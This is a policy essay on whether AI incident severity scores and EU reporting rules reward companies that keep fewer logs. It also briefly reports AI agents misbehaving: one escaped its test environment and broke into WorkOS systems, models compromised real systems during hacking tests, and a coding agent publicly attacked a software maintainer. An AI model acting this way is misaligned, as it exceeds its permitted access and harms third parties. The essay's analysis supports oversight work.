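# AI incident severity when evidence is missing: do reporting rules reward keeping fewer records?

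## Incidents, severity and what the records show

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, or an automated agent may break into a computer without permission. Companies that build or run AI systems rank such incidents by severity, and laws in the European Union and California require some of them to report the most serious ones to a public authority. Ranking and reporting both need evidence, and much of it comes from records that the company decides whether to keep. A company that keeps few records will often be unable to show that anything serious happened, and under some rules this may benefit the company.

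Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, run the same AI assistant for their customers. One weekend, the same fault makes both assistants attach strangers' documents to their replies. Alder keeps logs, which are timestamped records of what the system received, did and produced. Its engineers use them to count 412 misdirected replies, 61 of them with medical letters attached. Birch stores only a daily tally of conversations. After one customer complains, its engineers investigate and Birch announces that it has found no evidence of wider harm. The announcement is true, and Birch's incident now appears smaller than Alder's in its records. Birch lacks visibility, which is the share of relevant events that an organisation can detect and later reconstruct.

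People who catalogue incidents disagree about whether to include near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that caused harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from submitted reports, also includes events that nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and notes that lawmakers have mostly chosen narrower terms, such as the EU's "serious incident". A near miss has no victim to complain, so the operator's own records may be the only sign that it took place.

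### Harm, severity and confidence

Triage is the first sorting of alerts and incidents by urgency, usually before anyone has all the facts. Staff discard false alarms and assign each remaining incident a severity level, which rates how bad it is or could have been.

Harm, severity and confidence are easily confused. Harm is what happened to people, whether or not anyone finds out. Severity is an assessor's rating of that harm, and confidence is how well the evidence supports the rating. Alder and Birch did the same harm, but Alder's assessor rates it "high" and could defend that rating reply by reply, while Birch's assessor rates it "low". If the form has only one box, nobody who reads it a year later can tell whether "low" meant that little happened or that Birch knew little.

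Some cataloguers record confidence in a separate field. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme in which annotators mark each technical detail of a failure as "known" or "potential", so that later editors can change the label without touching the rest of the entry. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) also separate confidence about who acted from confidence about why. They rated sixteen entries on misbehaviour by AI agents. Confidence that an AI agent had acted was high in thirteen, but confidence in the explanation was high in only one, an academic experiment on pricing.

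Good logs would not close that gap entirely. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means claiming that the harm would not have occurred without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. Paeth and colleagues add that a developer's logs may not cover the relevant behaviour, or that someone may destroy or corrupt them. They expect some information to be missing even where reporting is compulsory. So Alder will also have to write "unknown" sometimes, though less often than Birch.

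### From event to database entry

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that an event must pass through to appear in one. Someone must be in a position to detect the harm, and someone must recognise an AI failure behind it. A record must be created and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

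Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". For example, suppose Alder and Birch each have 1,000 incidents, and Birch's poor logging halves its pass rate at each of the first three stages but does not affect the later ones.

| Stage | Alder: pass rate | Alder: incidents left | Birch: pass rate | Birch: incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 600 | 30% | 300 |
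| Attribution to AI | 50% | 300 | 25% | 75 |
| Recording | 80% | 240 | 40% | 30 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 24 | 10% | 3 |
| Capture by the database | 50% | 12 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Within scope | 75% | 9 | 75% | 1.1 |

Alder ends up with nine entries and Birch with about one. A journalist comparing the two counts would conclude that Alder was eight times as dangerous, although both companies had the same number of incidents and nobody at Birch hid anything.

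No one has measured the real pass rates, but there are signs that some events drop out at disclosure. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during tests by Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that a spokesperson for the firm declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. The disclosures that companies do make can also contain very little information. For ordinary data breaches, seven in ten US notices in 2025 gave no information about the cause, whereas nearly all notices in 2020 gave a cause, according to Identity Theft Resource Center figures reported by IT Brew (2026). The figures do not distinguish companies that did not know the cause from companies that knew and withheld it.

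Incident databases are also skewed because their editors rely heavily on the press. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive behaviour by AI systems in real use, notes that journalists favour events that are novel, emotive or deadly, so technical failures that kill no one tend to go unrecorded. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that had not yet led to harm. Neither total is an estimate of how many incidents occur. Some of the difference between them comes from duplicates, because the OECD's software tends to split a story into separate incidents when articles about it appear more than four days apart.

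Mengesha and colleagues also estimated from usage figures that, in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held 12 matching entries for that year, only six of which described individual people. Many of the conversations presumably led to no injury that anyone could have reported, so the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is still very large.

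Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the 4 million because OpenAI had published that around 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that its older models handled such conversations badly much more often than its newer ones. Google had released no comparable share for its Gemini chatbot as of May 2026. OpenAI's disclosure also raised the count of harm in the database. The cases that the researchers' software counted there rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of the rise, and one of them rests on OpenAI's own statement. A company that published no figures could not have added to the count in this way.

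### Who can see what

The earliest signs of an AI failure usually reach the company that built or runs the system. Its staff can screen the model's inputs and outputs and check the logs for anything they missed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contrasts the comprehensive data that developers and deployers can collect on their own systems with public databases, which hold only what someone has made public or volunteered. The company's information is also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

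A company has the least reason to report an incident that nobody else has noticed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how rarely companies report incidents. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the US-listed companies involved, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%, in those filings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, and a company may have disclosed an incident elsewhere. But the sample also consists of incidents that had already reached a public database, mostly through the press. It therefore contains few, if any, of the incidents that only the company knew about, which are the easiest to keep quiet. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that whoever operates the agent also controls the record, the labels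 and the timing.

Victims, by contrast, can see the harm but not where it came from. WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses, had this problem in the autumn of 2026. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), someone first got into an internal tool on 25 October, and the company noticed only on the 30th, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS told its customers on 2 November, still without knowing who was responsible. A security researcher then came forward and explained that his AI agent had escaped its test environment. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm confirmed this by matching his timestamps and request details against the company's logs. Establishing that an AI agent was involved therefore required records from both sides. If the researcher had kept no records or had not come forward, the event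 would probably have been recorded as an ordinary break-in by an unknown intruder and left the funnel at the attribution stage.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was in much the same position that July. It disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. According to OpenAI, its staff detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI then controlled what outside investigators could see. Gizmodo reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could examine only one week of the agents' activity and had six days in OpenAI's offices to do it.

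### What "no evidence of harm" is worth

The phrase has a long history in data breaches. In 2013 WorldVentures Marketing told customers that someone might have had access to its servers, which held their card numbers, for almost five months, but that it had no evidence of anyone taking the card data. In *If you don't know whether data were extracted*, a post on a site that tracks breaches, Dissent (2013) asked why a company that did not know whether data had been taken should call the risk low. The complaint is sound, and simple arithmetic can make it precise.

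A search that finds nothing is informative to the extent that it would have found something had there been something to find. Suppose that Alder and Birch have a second fault, and that this time both search their records and come up empty. Before the search, an investigator puts the chance of wider harm at 30% for each. If harm did occur, there is a 95% chance that Alder's records would show it and a 20% chance that Birch's would. Assume also that records never show harm that did not happen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of harm after the empty search:

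- Alder: (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 2%
- Birch: (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26%

Alder's search found nothing, which nearly settled the question. Birch's search also found nothing, but it lowered the investigator's estimate only from 30% to 26%. Both companies can publish the same statement that they found no evidence, and a reader who does not know how good each company's records are cannot tell how strongly the statement is supported.

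Coverage of 20% is realistic, since Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered that share of samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases. If an agent misbehaved in only one randomly chosen sample of such a run, there was an 80% chance that the monitors did not cover that sample.

Birch could fairly object that harm probably did not occur on these numbers, and that a 26% probability is no basis for treating the company as though it had. The starting figure of 30% is also a guess, and it could be too high or too low. A company that skimps on logging may also skimp on safeguards, in which case the investigator should have started higher. But the calculation does rule out treating the lack of recorded harm at Birch as a finding of low harm. Mengesha and colleagues list missing data being "treated as absence of harm" among the main problems with raw incident counts.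 They decline to give an estimate when the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of a hundred.

The gap in Birch's records could help or hurt it, depending on what it has to prove. A forensic investigator interviewed by NetDiligence (2016) warned that without logs it is "hard to disprove that a data breach occurred", so the gap hurts a company that must disprove one. But it helps if a duty to report begins only once someone has established harm. It is therefore unclear whether lower visibility earns a company a lower severity level or no duty to report. Even if it does, companies may not be recording less for that reason. Storage costs money and logs of users' conversations raise privacy problems, so Birch may have kept few records for years without anyone there noticing that the rules favoured it.

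## How scoring schemes turn weak evidence into low severity

Some scoring schemes would give a company like Birch a lower severity level. They contain an evidence discount, which is any rule that lowers assessed severity because the evidence is uncertain or incomplete. In its simplest form the discount is a multiplication:

severity = base harm × evidence factor

Base harm is a rating of how bad the incident was, for instance from 0 to 10. The evidence factor reflects how well the facts support that rating, and it never exceeds 1. Complete evidence leaves the score unchanged, and anything less lowers it. An assessor who suspects that an incident was worse than the records show cannot use the factor to raise the score.

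Singh proposes a design of this kind for AI security incidents in *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine*. The scheme is not in force, and Singh published it to stop anyone from patenting the method. The calculation starts from the worst type of harm present. Other types of harm add half their combined weight, up to a cap, so that many minor harms cannot equal one severe harm. The circumstances of the attack then add progressively smaller amounts. The engine multiplies the result by the larger of two numbers, one for how many people the incident affected and one for how far the failure spread (its "blast radius"). Finally, it applies a factor that can lower the score but never raise it. It depends on how confident the assessor is about who or what was responsible, how far the investigation has got, and how good the evidence is.

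If an unfinished investigation lowers the score, as the design implies, an incident will look mildest in its first hours, when staff are deciding how quickly to respond. Singh includes a safeguard. The part of the engine that determines whether an incident must be reported to a regulator rates its answer as high, medium or low confidence, and a person must review any low-confidence case. A careful reviewer may notice that the score is low only because the logs are missing. But the reviewer has no more logs than the engine had, so the outcome depends heavily on what the company tells reviewers to do when they lack the evidence to judge a case.

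### The same incident at two companies

Suppose the same fault does the same harm over a weekend at two companies, Alder, which has full logs, and Birch, which has only a daily tally and one complaint. Both must report any incident that scores 7 or more. The score is a base score for harm, here 8, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the evidence. Alder's full logs give a factor of 1.0, so its incident scores 8 and Alder reports it. If thin logs give a factor of 0.7, a number assumed here for illustration, Birch's incident scores 5.6 and Birch doesn't have to report it.

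That comparison favors the scheme because it assumes that Birch's assessor enters the correct base score. Birch can prove only that one customer received one wrong document. An assessor who rates only proven harm might enter 5 instead of 8, and the discount would then lower the score further.

| Case | Base score | Evidence factor | Final score | Report due at 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, full logs | 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
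| Birch, base score reflects the real harm | 8 | 0.7 | 5.6 | No |
| Birch, base score reflects proven harm only | 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | No |
| Birch, proven harm only, discount abolished | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | No |

In the third row, the same missing logs lower the score twice, first by hiding most of the harm and then by weakening the evidence for the rest. The fourth row shows that deleting the evidence factor may not be enough to fix such a scheme. Birch's score rises from 3.5 to 5, which is still too low for a report.

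In Singh's engine, the first of these losses could arise from the number of people affected, since Birch cannot count them. The engine takes the larger of the two multipliers, which gives some protection. Birch's engineers may be able to work out from the code how far the fault could have spread, even with no record of where it did, and a generous reading of "blast radius" would let them use that estimate.

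If assessors rate only proven harm and the factor never exceeds 1, thin logs can never produce a higher score than full logs. Alder's records could have cleared it of suspected harm, but that would not have lowered its score, because this rule never counts suspected harm. The discount mostly affects incidents just above the threshold. With a base score of 8, Birch falls below the reporting threshold whenever its factor is below 0.875 (7 ÷ 8). With a base score of 10, the factor would have to be below 0.7. A true catastrophe would probably still be reported, unless the missing records had also lowered its base score.

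### The precedent in software security

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used in software security, is a well-documented precedent. It rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and companies use the scores to help decide what to fix first. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the system. The comparison with incident schemes is only partial, because CVSS rates weaknesses that someone could exploit rather than events that have happened.

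CVSS 3.1 lets an analyst adjust a flaw's base score with a metric called Report Confidence, which multiplies the score by 1.0 for "Confirmed", 0.96 for "Reasonable" and 0.92 for "Unknown". Suppose a flaw has a base score of 7.2 and the analyst chooses "Unknown", with every other adjustment neutral. The product is 6.624. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, as the security company Sophos explains in *Prioritizing patching*, so the final score is 6.7. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, starts the High band at 7.0, so the flaw drops from High to Medium. If the analyst chose "Reasonable" instead, the product would be 6.912, which rounds up to 7.0 and stays High.

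The same calculation moves every base score from 7.0 to 7.5 down a band when confidence is "Unknown", but leaves 7.6 in the same band. This mild discount would lower Birch's base score of 8 to 7.4, and Birch would still have to report the incident. The harm an evidence factor does therefore depends heavily on its size, and 0.7 is far harsher than any value in the Report Confidence scale.

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives two reasons for the discount. A flaw is more urgent when it is certain to exist, and confirmed technical details suggest how much would-be attackers know. The second reason has no obvious equivalent for an incident that is already over. A precise count of Alder's misdirected letters, for example, does not put anyone at greater risk.

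FIRST's example of "Unknown" is a program that crashes now and then, in a way nobody can reproduce, with signs of corrupted memory that might point to something worse. Discounting this report is reasonable because further testing may show whether the flaw is real. Other researchers can run the same software, and a working exploit is enough to confirm the flaw even if the vendor never acknowledges it. But nobody can rerun the events of Birch's weekend, so if Birch did not record which documents went to whom, its factor may stay at 0.7 permanently.

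The specification is also inconsistent about missing information. An analyst who has too little information to choose a value can leave Report Confidence as "Not Defined", which has the same effect on the score as "Confirmed", but choosing "Unknown" lowers the score. Two analysts with much the same doubts could therefore score the same flaw differently, with the lower score coming from the analyst who recorded those doubts.

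FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) dropped the Report Confidence metric. The base score now assumes a reasonable worst case, and missing threat information defaults to the value that gives the highest severity, which is that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The score falls if an organisation confirms that nobody has exploited the flaw and that no exploit code or instructions are public. The organisation therefore needs evidence to claim a lower score, although its ability to confirm that there were no attacks still depends on how well someone was monitoring for them.

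FIRST's overview page, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, records that the threat measures were "simplified and clarified" and that Report Confidence, the evidence discount, was removed. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* explains that analysts almost always chose the same values, so the measure told users little. Neither source cites a flaw in evidence discounts as the reason for the change. Public sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database also typically publish only the base score, which never included the discount. CVSS is therefore a working example of both designs, but it provides very little evidence about how a discount changes behaviour when money or legal duties depend on it.

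### When doubt removes the case altogether

A gate is a harsher kind of discount, in which the formula's evidence factor can only be 0 or 1. An incident must meet some condition before anyone considers its severity, and an incident that fails is dropped. For AI incidents, the condition is usually that an AI system helped cause the harm.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a process with such a gate to decide which incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten documented incidents. Assessors work through eight criteria in order. They first ask whether AI was a causal factor and whether the incident is within scope. The third criterion lists a few situations that call for immediate escalation even if no one has been harmed, such as an AI system helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The remaining criteria cover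 links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible harm and near misses.

Five incidents ended in "escalate", including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude and a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. Two ended in "alert", the middle outcome, which means countries should share information or offer support. The process discarded three.

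One of the three was an alleged plot in India, disrupted by the authorities, to use the poison ricin. The case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. It therefore never reached the third criterion, which is meant to identify AI assistance with weapons of this kind before anyone dies.

Discarding the plot is defensible on those facts. The police had already intervened, and a process that escalated every crime in which someone might have consulted a chatbot would soon be useless. But the gate treats cases where nobody has confirmed AI involvement the same way as cases where AI was not involved. If a plotter has asked a chatbot for help, the provider's logs may be the best evidence of it. If the provider kept no logs, the case could remain unconfirmed permanently, and the gate would then remove it.

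The other two discards had little to do with weak evidence. One concerned military targeting, which the test treated as out of scope. In the other, OpenAI had allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the assessors judged that AI could have helped detect the danger but had not caused it. Cases with missing information were not always discarded. An AI coding agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its work, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. The incident still received an alert because the involvement of an AI agent was clear enough.

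So only one of the ten outcomes depended on unconfirmed causation. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents themselves, tested a process they had designed, and acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. The exercise shows how a gate can screen out a potentially grave case, but it does not measure how often this would happen.

It also shows another way poor records can lower the base score. Each of the Grok images might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, but the case escalated because assessors could group them as one pattern with a shared cause. To group events, someone has to know that the separate events exist and what connects them. Alder can group its 412 replies, but Birch has only one complaint, which looks like a one-off mistake. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the wider problem that the developers who see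 the early signs have the least reason to report them.

A gate can admit incidents that have not been confirmed. The AI Incident Database also requires a causal link, but *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would *probably* have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A public source must support the essential facts, and an allegation can be enough. Editors mark the doubt with words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly", or in a note. They can put material that describes a hazard without a qualifying event into a separate category of "issues". A public catalogue can accept this uncertainty more easily than a regulator can, because an entry does not oblige anyone to send investigators.

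### Keeping confidence in its own column

The alternative to discounting is to record severity and confidence separately and show both. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar approach for the causes of a failure, in which annotators label each cause "known" or "potential", so any doubt is recorded against the specific cause. Annotators also store the passages they relied on and their reasons, so a later editor can see why they chose "potential". A severity scheme would need to do the same for the amount of harm.

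Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to rate entries in the AI Incident Database for ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. The tool gives a separate confidence rating that reflects whether the reports contained enough information. Spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and Mylius traced some of the wider disagreements to sparse or inconsistent reports. Two points is a large error on the 1-to-5 scale in the MIT Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*. A reader who saw only the severity ratings could not tell which ones were based on a few lines of news copy.

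A confidence column does not help much if the severity column already records missing information as low severity. The public version of this tool, the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, places incidents with no reported harm of a given type in the "Negligible" band. That band therefore mixes incidents where someone looked and found almost no harm with incidents where no report mentioned the subject. If a news story about Birch's weekend did not mention medical records, the incident could be rated "Negligible" for some types of harm, and it would then count as a mild case in a chart of severity. By contrast, GDELT Cloud, a commercial database of world events, leaves the severity field empty when it finds no sign of how severe an event was, and its documentation states that an empty field never means zero.

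Some security software already uses separate values like these to triage incidents. Wazuh's *Reading an incident*, the manual for a tool that helps security teams sort alerts, lists four values for each incident. The verdict is what the evidence indicates so far. Severity is how damaging this kind of activity would be if it were real. Verifying the evidence does not change it, so a lack of proof does not lower an alert's severity. Evidence strength is the amount of independent proof. Response priority is how urgently staff should act, and it can be high before anyone has confirmed the incident. Thin records can still hide an incident from this tool, because severity comes from the detection rules that fired, and an attack that triggers no rule gets no severity value.

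Recording severity and confidence in separate columns doesn't settle how a reporting rule will use them. If a company must report every high-severity incident and state its confidence, the regulator learns of both the incident and Birch's doubts. If the company must report only incidents with high severity *and* high confidence, the rule brings back the gate, because a severe incident with weak evidence need not be reported.

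### When a discount makes sense

Discounting severity when evidence is weak can be reasonable. Investigators are scarce and many alerts are false, so a team that treats every unverified report as a disaster will waste time and may start to ignore alarms. Suppose a team can examine only one of two alerts. The first is 90% likely to be genuine and would rate 6 if it were. The second is 10% likely to be genuine and would rate 9. Multiplying probability by severity gives 5.4 and 0.9, so the team examines the first. If the evidence factor is the probability that an alert is genuine, the product is the expected severity, and ranking alerts by it is a sensible use of limited staff.

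However, multiplying makes sense only if a score of 8 means twice as much harm as a score of 4, and severity scales rarely work that way. If each extra point meant ten times as much harm, the second alert would have over a hundred times the expected harm of the first, and the team would have made the wrong choice.

It also assumes that the alternative to a genuine alert is no harm. That fits a false alarm well. It does not fit Birch, which knows that the fault occurred and lacks only a measure of the damage. The realistic alternatives there are a little harm, a moderate amount and a lot. Statisticians have a standard way of handling a weak measurement of this sort, called shrinkage, which moves the estimate toward the average for similar cases:

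estimate = weight × own evidence + (1 − weight) × average for similar events

The weight lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the quality of the evidence. The multiplicative discount is the same formula with the average set to zero. Setting it to zero amounts to assuming that when a company knows nothing about an incident, the best guess is that no harm occurred.

Suppose that faults which send customers' documents to strangers have an average severity of 6.5, and that the limited evidence about Birch's incident points to 8. The two methods then give these scores:

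| Weight on the company's own evidence | Moved toward the average of 6.5 | Moved toward zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.55 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.7, Birch would have to report under the first method but not the second. Shrinkage can also raise a score. If the assessor starts from the 5 that Birch can prove, a weight of 0.7 gives 5.45 and a weight of 0.2 gives 6.2, so weaker evidence produces a higher score.

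This rule is better than multiplying, but it would not fully solve the problem. When the evidence supports a score of 8, Birch's score still falls below the threshold of 7 if the weight on that evidence is under one third, because the average for similar events is below the threshold. A company whose incident is worse than usual can therefore still get a lower score by keeping poor records. A regulator could prevent this by scoring the incident at the top of its plausible range, but that would cause more false alarms.

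The average is also hard to know because it has to come from recorded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts depend on how widely people use a system and how readily they report its failures, as well as on how often harm occurs. If the records come mainly from companies like Birch, many of the past ratings will be too low, and so will the average. If they come mainly from the press, which prefers dramatic cases, the average may be too high.

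A shortage of staff gives a team a reason to look at the first alert before the second, but much less reason to record the second as minor or to keep it from a regulator who could set its own priorities. A low rating can also keep the evidence weak, because logs often expire after a few weeks and may be gone by the time someone opens an uncertain incident at the bottom of the queue. When a quick check could show whether an incident was trivial or grave, low confidence is a reason to look sooner. Singh's compulsory human review is consistent with this, even though the factor in the same engine lowers the score.

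## When AI laws require a report, and what the company must know first

Reporting laws usually set a reporting trigger, the condition under which a company must report an event, rather than multiplying severity by an evidence factor. Having few records matters most when the trigger requires the company to know both that harm occurred and that its AI caused it. Some triggers require only suspicion, so keeping few logs is a less effective way to avoid them, although someone at the company must still suspect something.

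The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents".

### High-risk systems in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is "serious" if it causes one of these four outcomes, even indirectly:

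- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. The provider does not have to report near misses, because they have not led to harm.

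A provider must therefore first know that one of these harms has happened. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell recruitment software with the same fault, which makes both products reject qualified women. Alder keeps full logs, which show 3,100 wrongful rejections at 40 employers. Birch keeps almost no logs and has only a complaint from one applicant.

That difference could decide whether Birch has to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". This limit is sensible because authorities don't want a stream of trivial cases, but Birch, unlike Alder, can't prove the scale. Birch's best guide is the draft's example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender, which sets no minimum number. An engineer who found the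 fault in the code might therefore conclude that a report was due.

The Commission issued this draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It planned to publish a final version afterwards, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). It is unclear whether the final version has appeared, and its wording may differ from the draft's.

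The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the company using the system becomes aware of the serious incident. Article 73 has no rule that treats a provider as aware of what decent monitoring would have shown it. If Birch stores too little to notice the rejections and nobody complains, no deadline starts. Birch may still hear from its customers, because a company that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider immediately about any serious incident it identifies. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. But each employer sees only its own applicants, which limits what it can identify.

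The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The limit is two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that breaches EU law and harms people's collective interests in several member states.

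The duty to report is less clear when a provider knows about the harm but lacks the logs to connect it to its system. The words "in any event" suggest that the provider must still report by day 15. But Article 3(49) makes the connection part of the definition, so the provider could argue that it is aware of a harm but not yet of a *serious incident*. Requiring a report by day 15 seems the better reading, because the Commission describes the duty as an early-warning system, and waiting for proof would delay the warning. A provider with thin records would still have a strong incentive to argue for the other reading.

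The draft guidance sets a somewhat lower standard. The test is whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the malfunction, and an answer that is only "reasonably likely" or "more probable" is enough. Those two phrases set different standards. If Birch estimated a 30% chance that its software caused a rejection, that might well count as reasonably likely, but it would not be more probable than not.

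An indirect cause is also enough. If an AI system misreads a scan and the doctor who relies on it makes the wrong diagnosis, the patient's injury counts. This brings more incidents within the rule, but someone then has to reconstruct more steps, including what the system displayed and what the doctor did about it. *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes the draft for assuming a single system and a one-to-one cause. When several companies' systems interact, one company's logs may not be enough to establish what happened, even if every company kept its own carefully.

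Finally, Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline, and complete it later, so missing logs are a poor excuse for filing late. For critical infrastructure, the draft also advises providers to file an initial report if they still cannot tell after two days whether the disruption is irreversible. Uncertainty is then a reason to report, whereas under most of the scoring schemes in the last section it made a report less likely.

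The article does not explain what a complete report would contain if the records never existed. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft counts changes to log files and the disabling of monitoring tools as such alterations. This duty helps to preserve Alder's logs, but it begins only once a provider has reported, and it does not make up for the logs that Birch never made.

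### Which EU duties apply now

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It delayed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and until 2028 for other high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

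An online copy of the EU AI Act still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, not Chapter III. Taken literally, the duty to report already applies. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so a provider could argue that there is nothing to report on until December 2027. The Act's logging duties for these systems are also in Chapter III. If Article 73 does apply today, it applies to providers whom the Act may not yet require to keep the logs that a good report would need.

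According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the amendment also requires a defined class of providers to report directly to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but keeps the same deadlines.

The position is much clearer for general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, a timetable set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

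### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Keeping track is a separate duty from reporting, so a provider that recorded nothing might breach the article even if it never learned of an incident. The provider could argue that the duty covers only information about serious incidents, and that nobody has shown that one occurred.

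The article sets no fixed deadline, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats this gap as an obstacle to enforcement. The definition in Article 3(49) also refers to AI systems, not models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of the detail. It sets deadlines close to those in Article 73, with one new category.

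| | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| The period starts when the company becomes aware of | the serious incident | its model's involvement in the incident |

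The last row matters most for a company with few records. If burglars use Birch's model to break into a bank's computers, Birch may read about the break-in the next morning and have no idea that its model was involved. The five days start only when Birch becomes aware of that involvement, and without logs it may never find out. The Code also covers incidents in which the company suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood", but the deadline still runs from awareness. A strict reader could conclude that a merely suspected incident has no deadline at all, though the drafters are unlikely to have intended that.

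A recital in the Code warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices, and concludes that companies need to track and document it beforehand. But signatories promise only to *consider* a list of example monitoring methods, one of which is privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs. They make a firmer promise to review outside sources such as police reports, the press and social media, and to help users and other companies report incidents to them.

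Signatories must also keep their documentation for at least five years. This covers the relevant information they gathered, so a company that gathered little information has few records to keep.

The third draft of the Code, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, seemed to excuse thin records. It said companies would describe the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". The final version dropped that phrase, and companies must now provide the chain of events, the harm, the victims, the root cause and the other required items "to the best of their knowledge".

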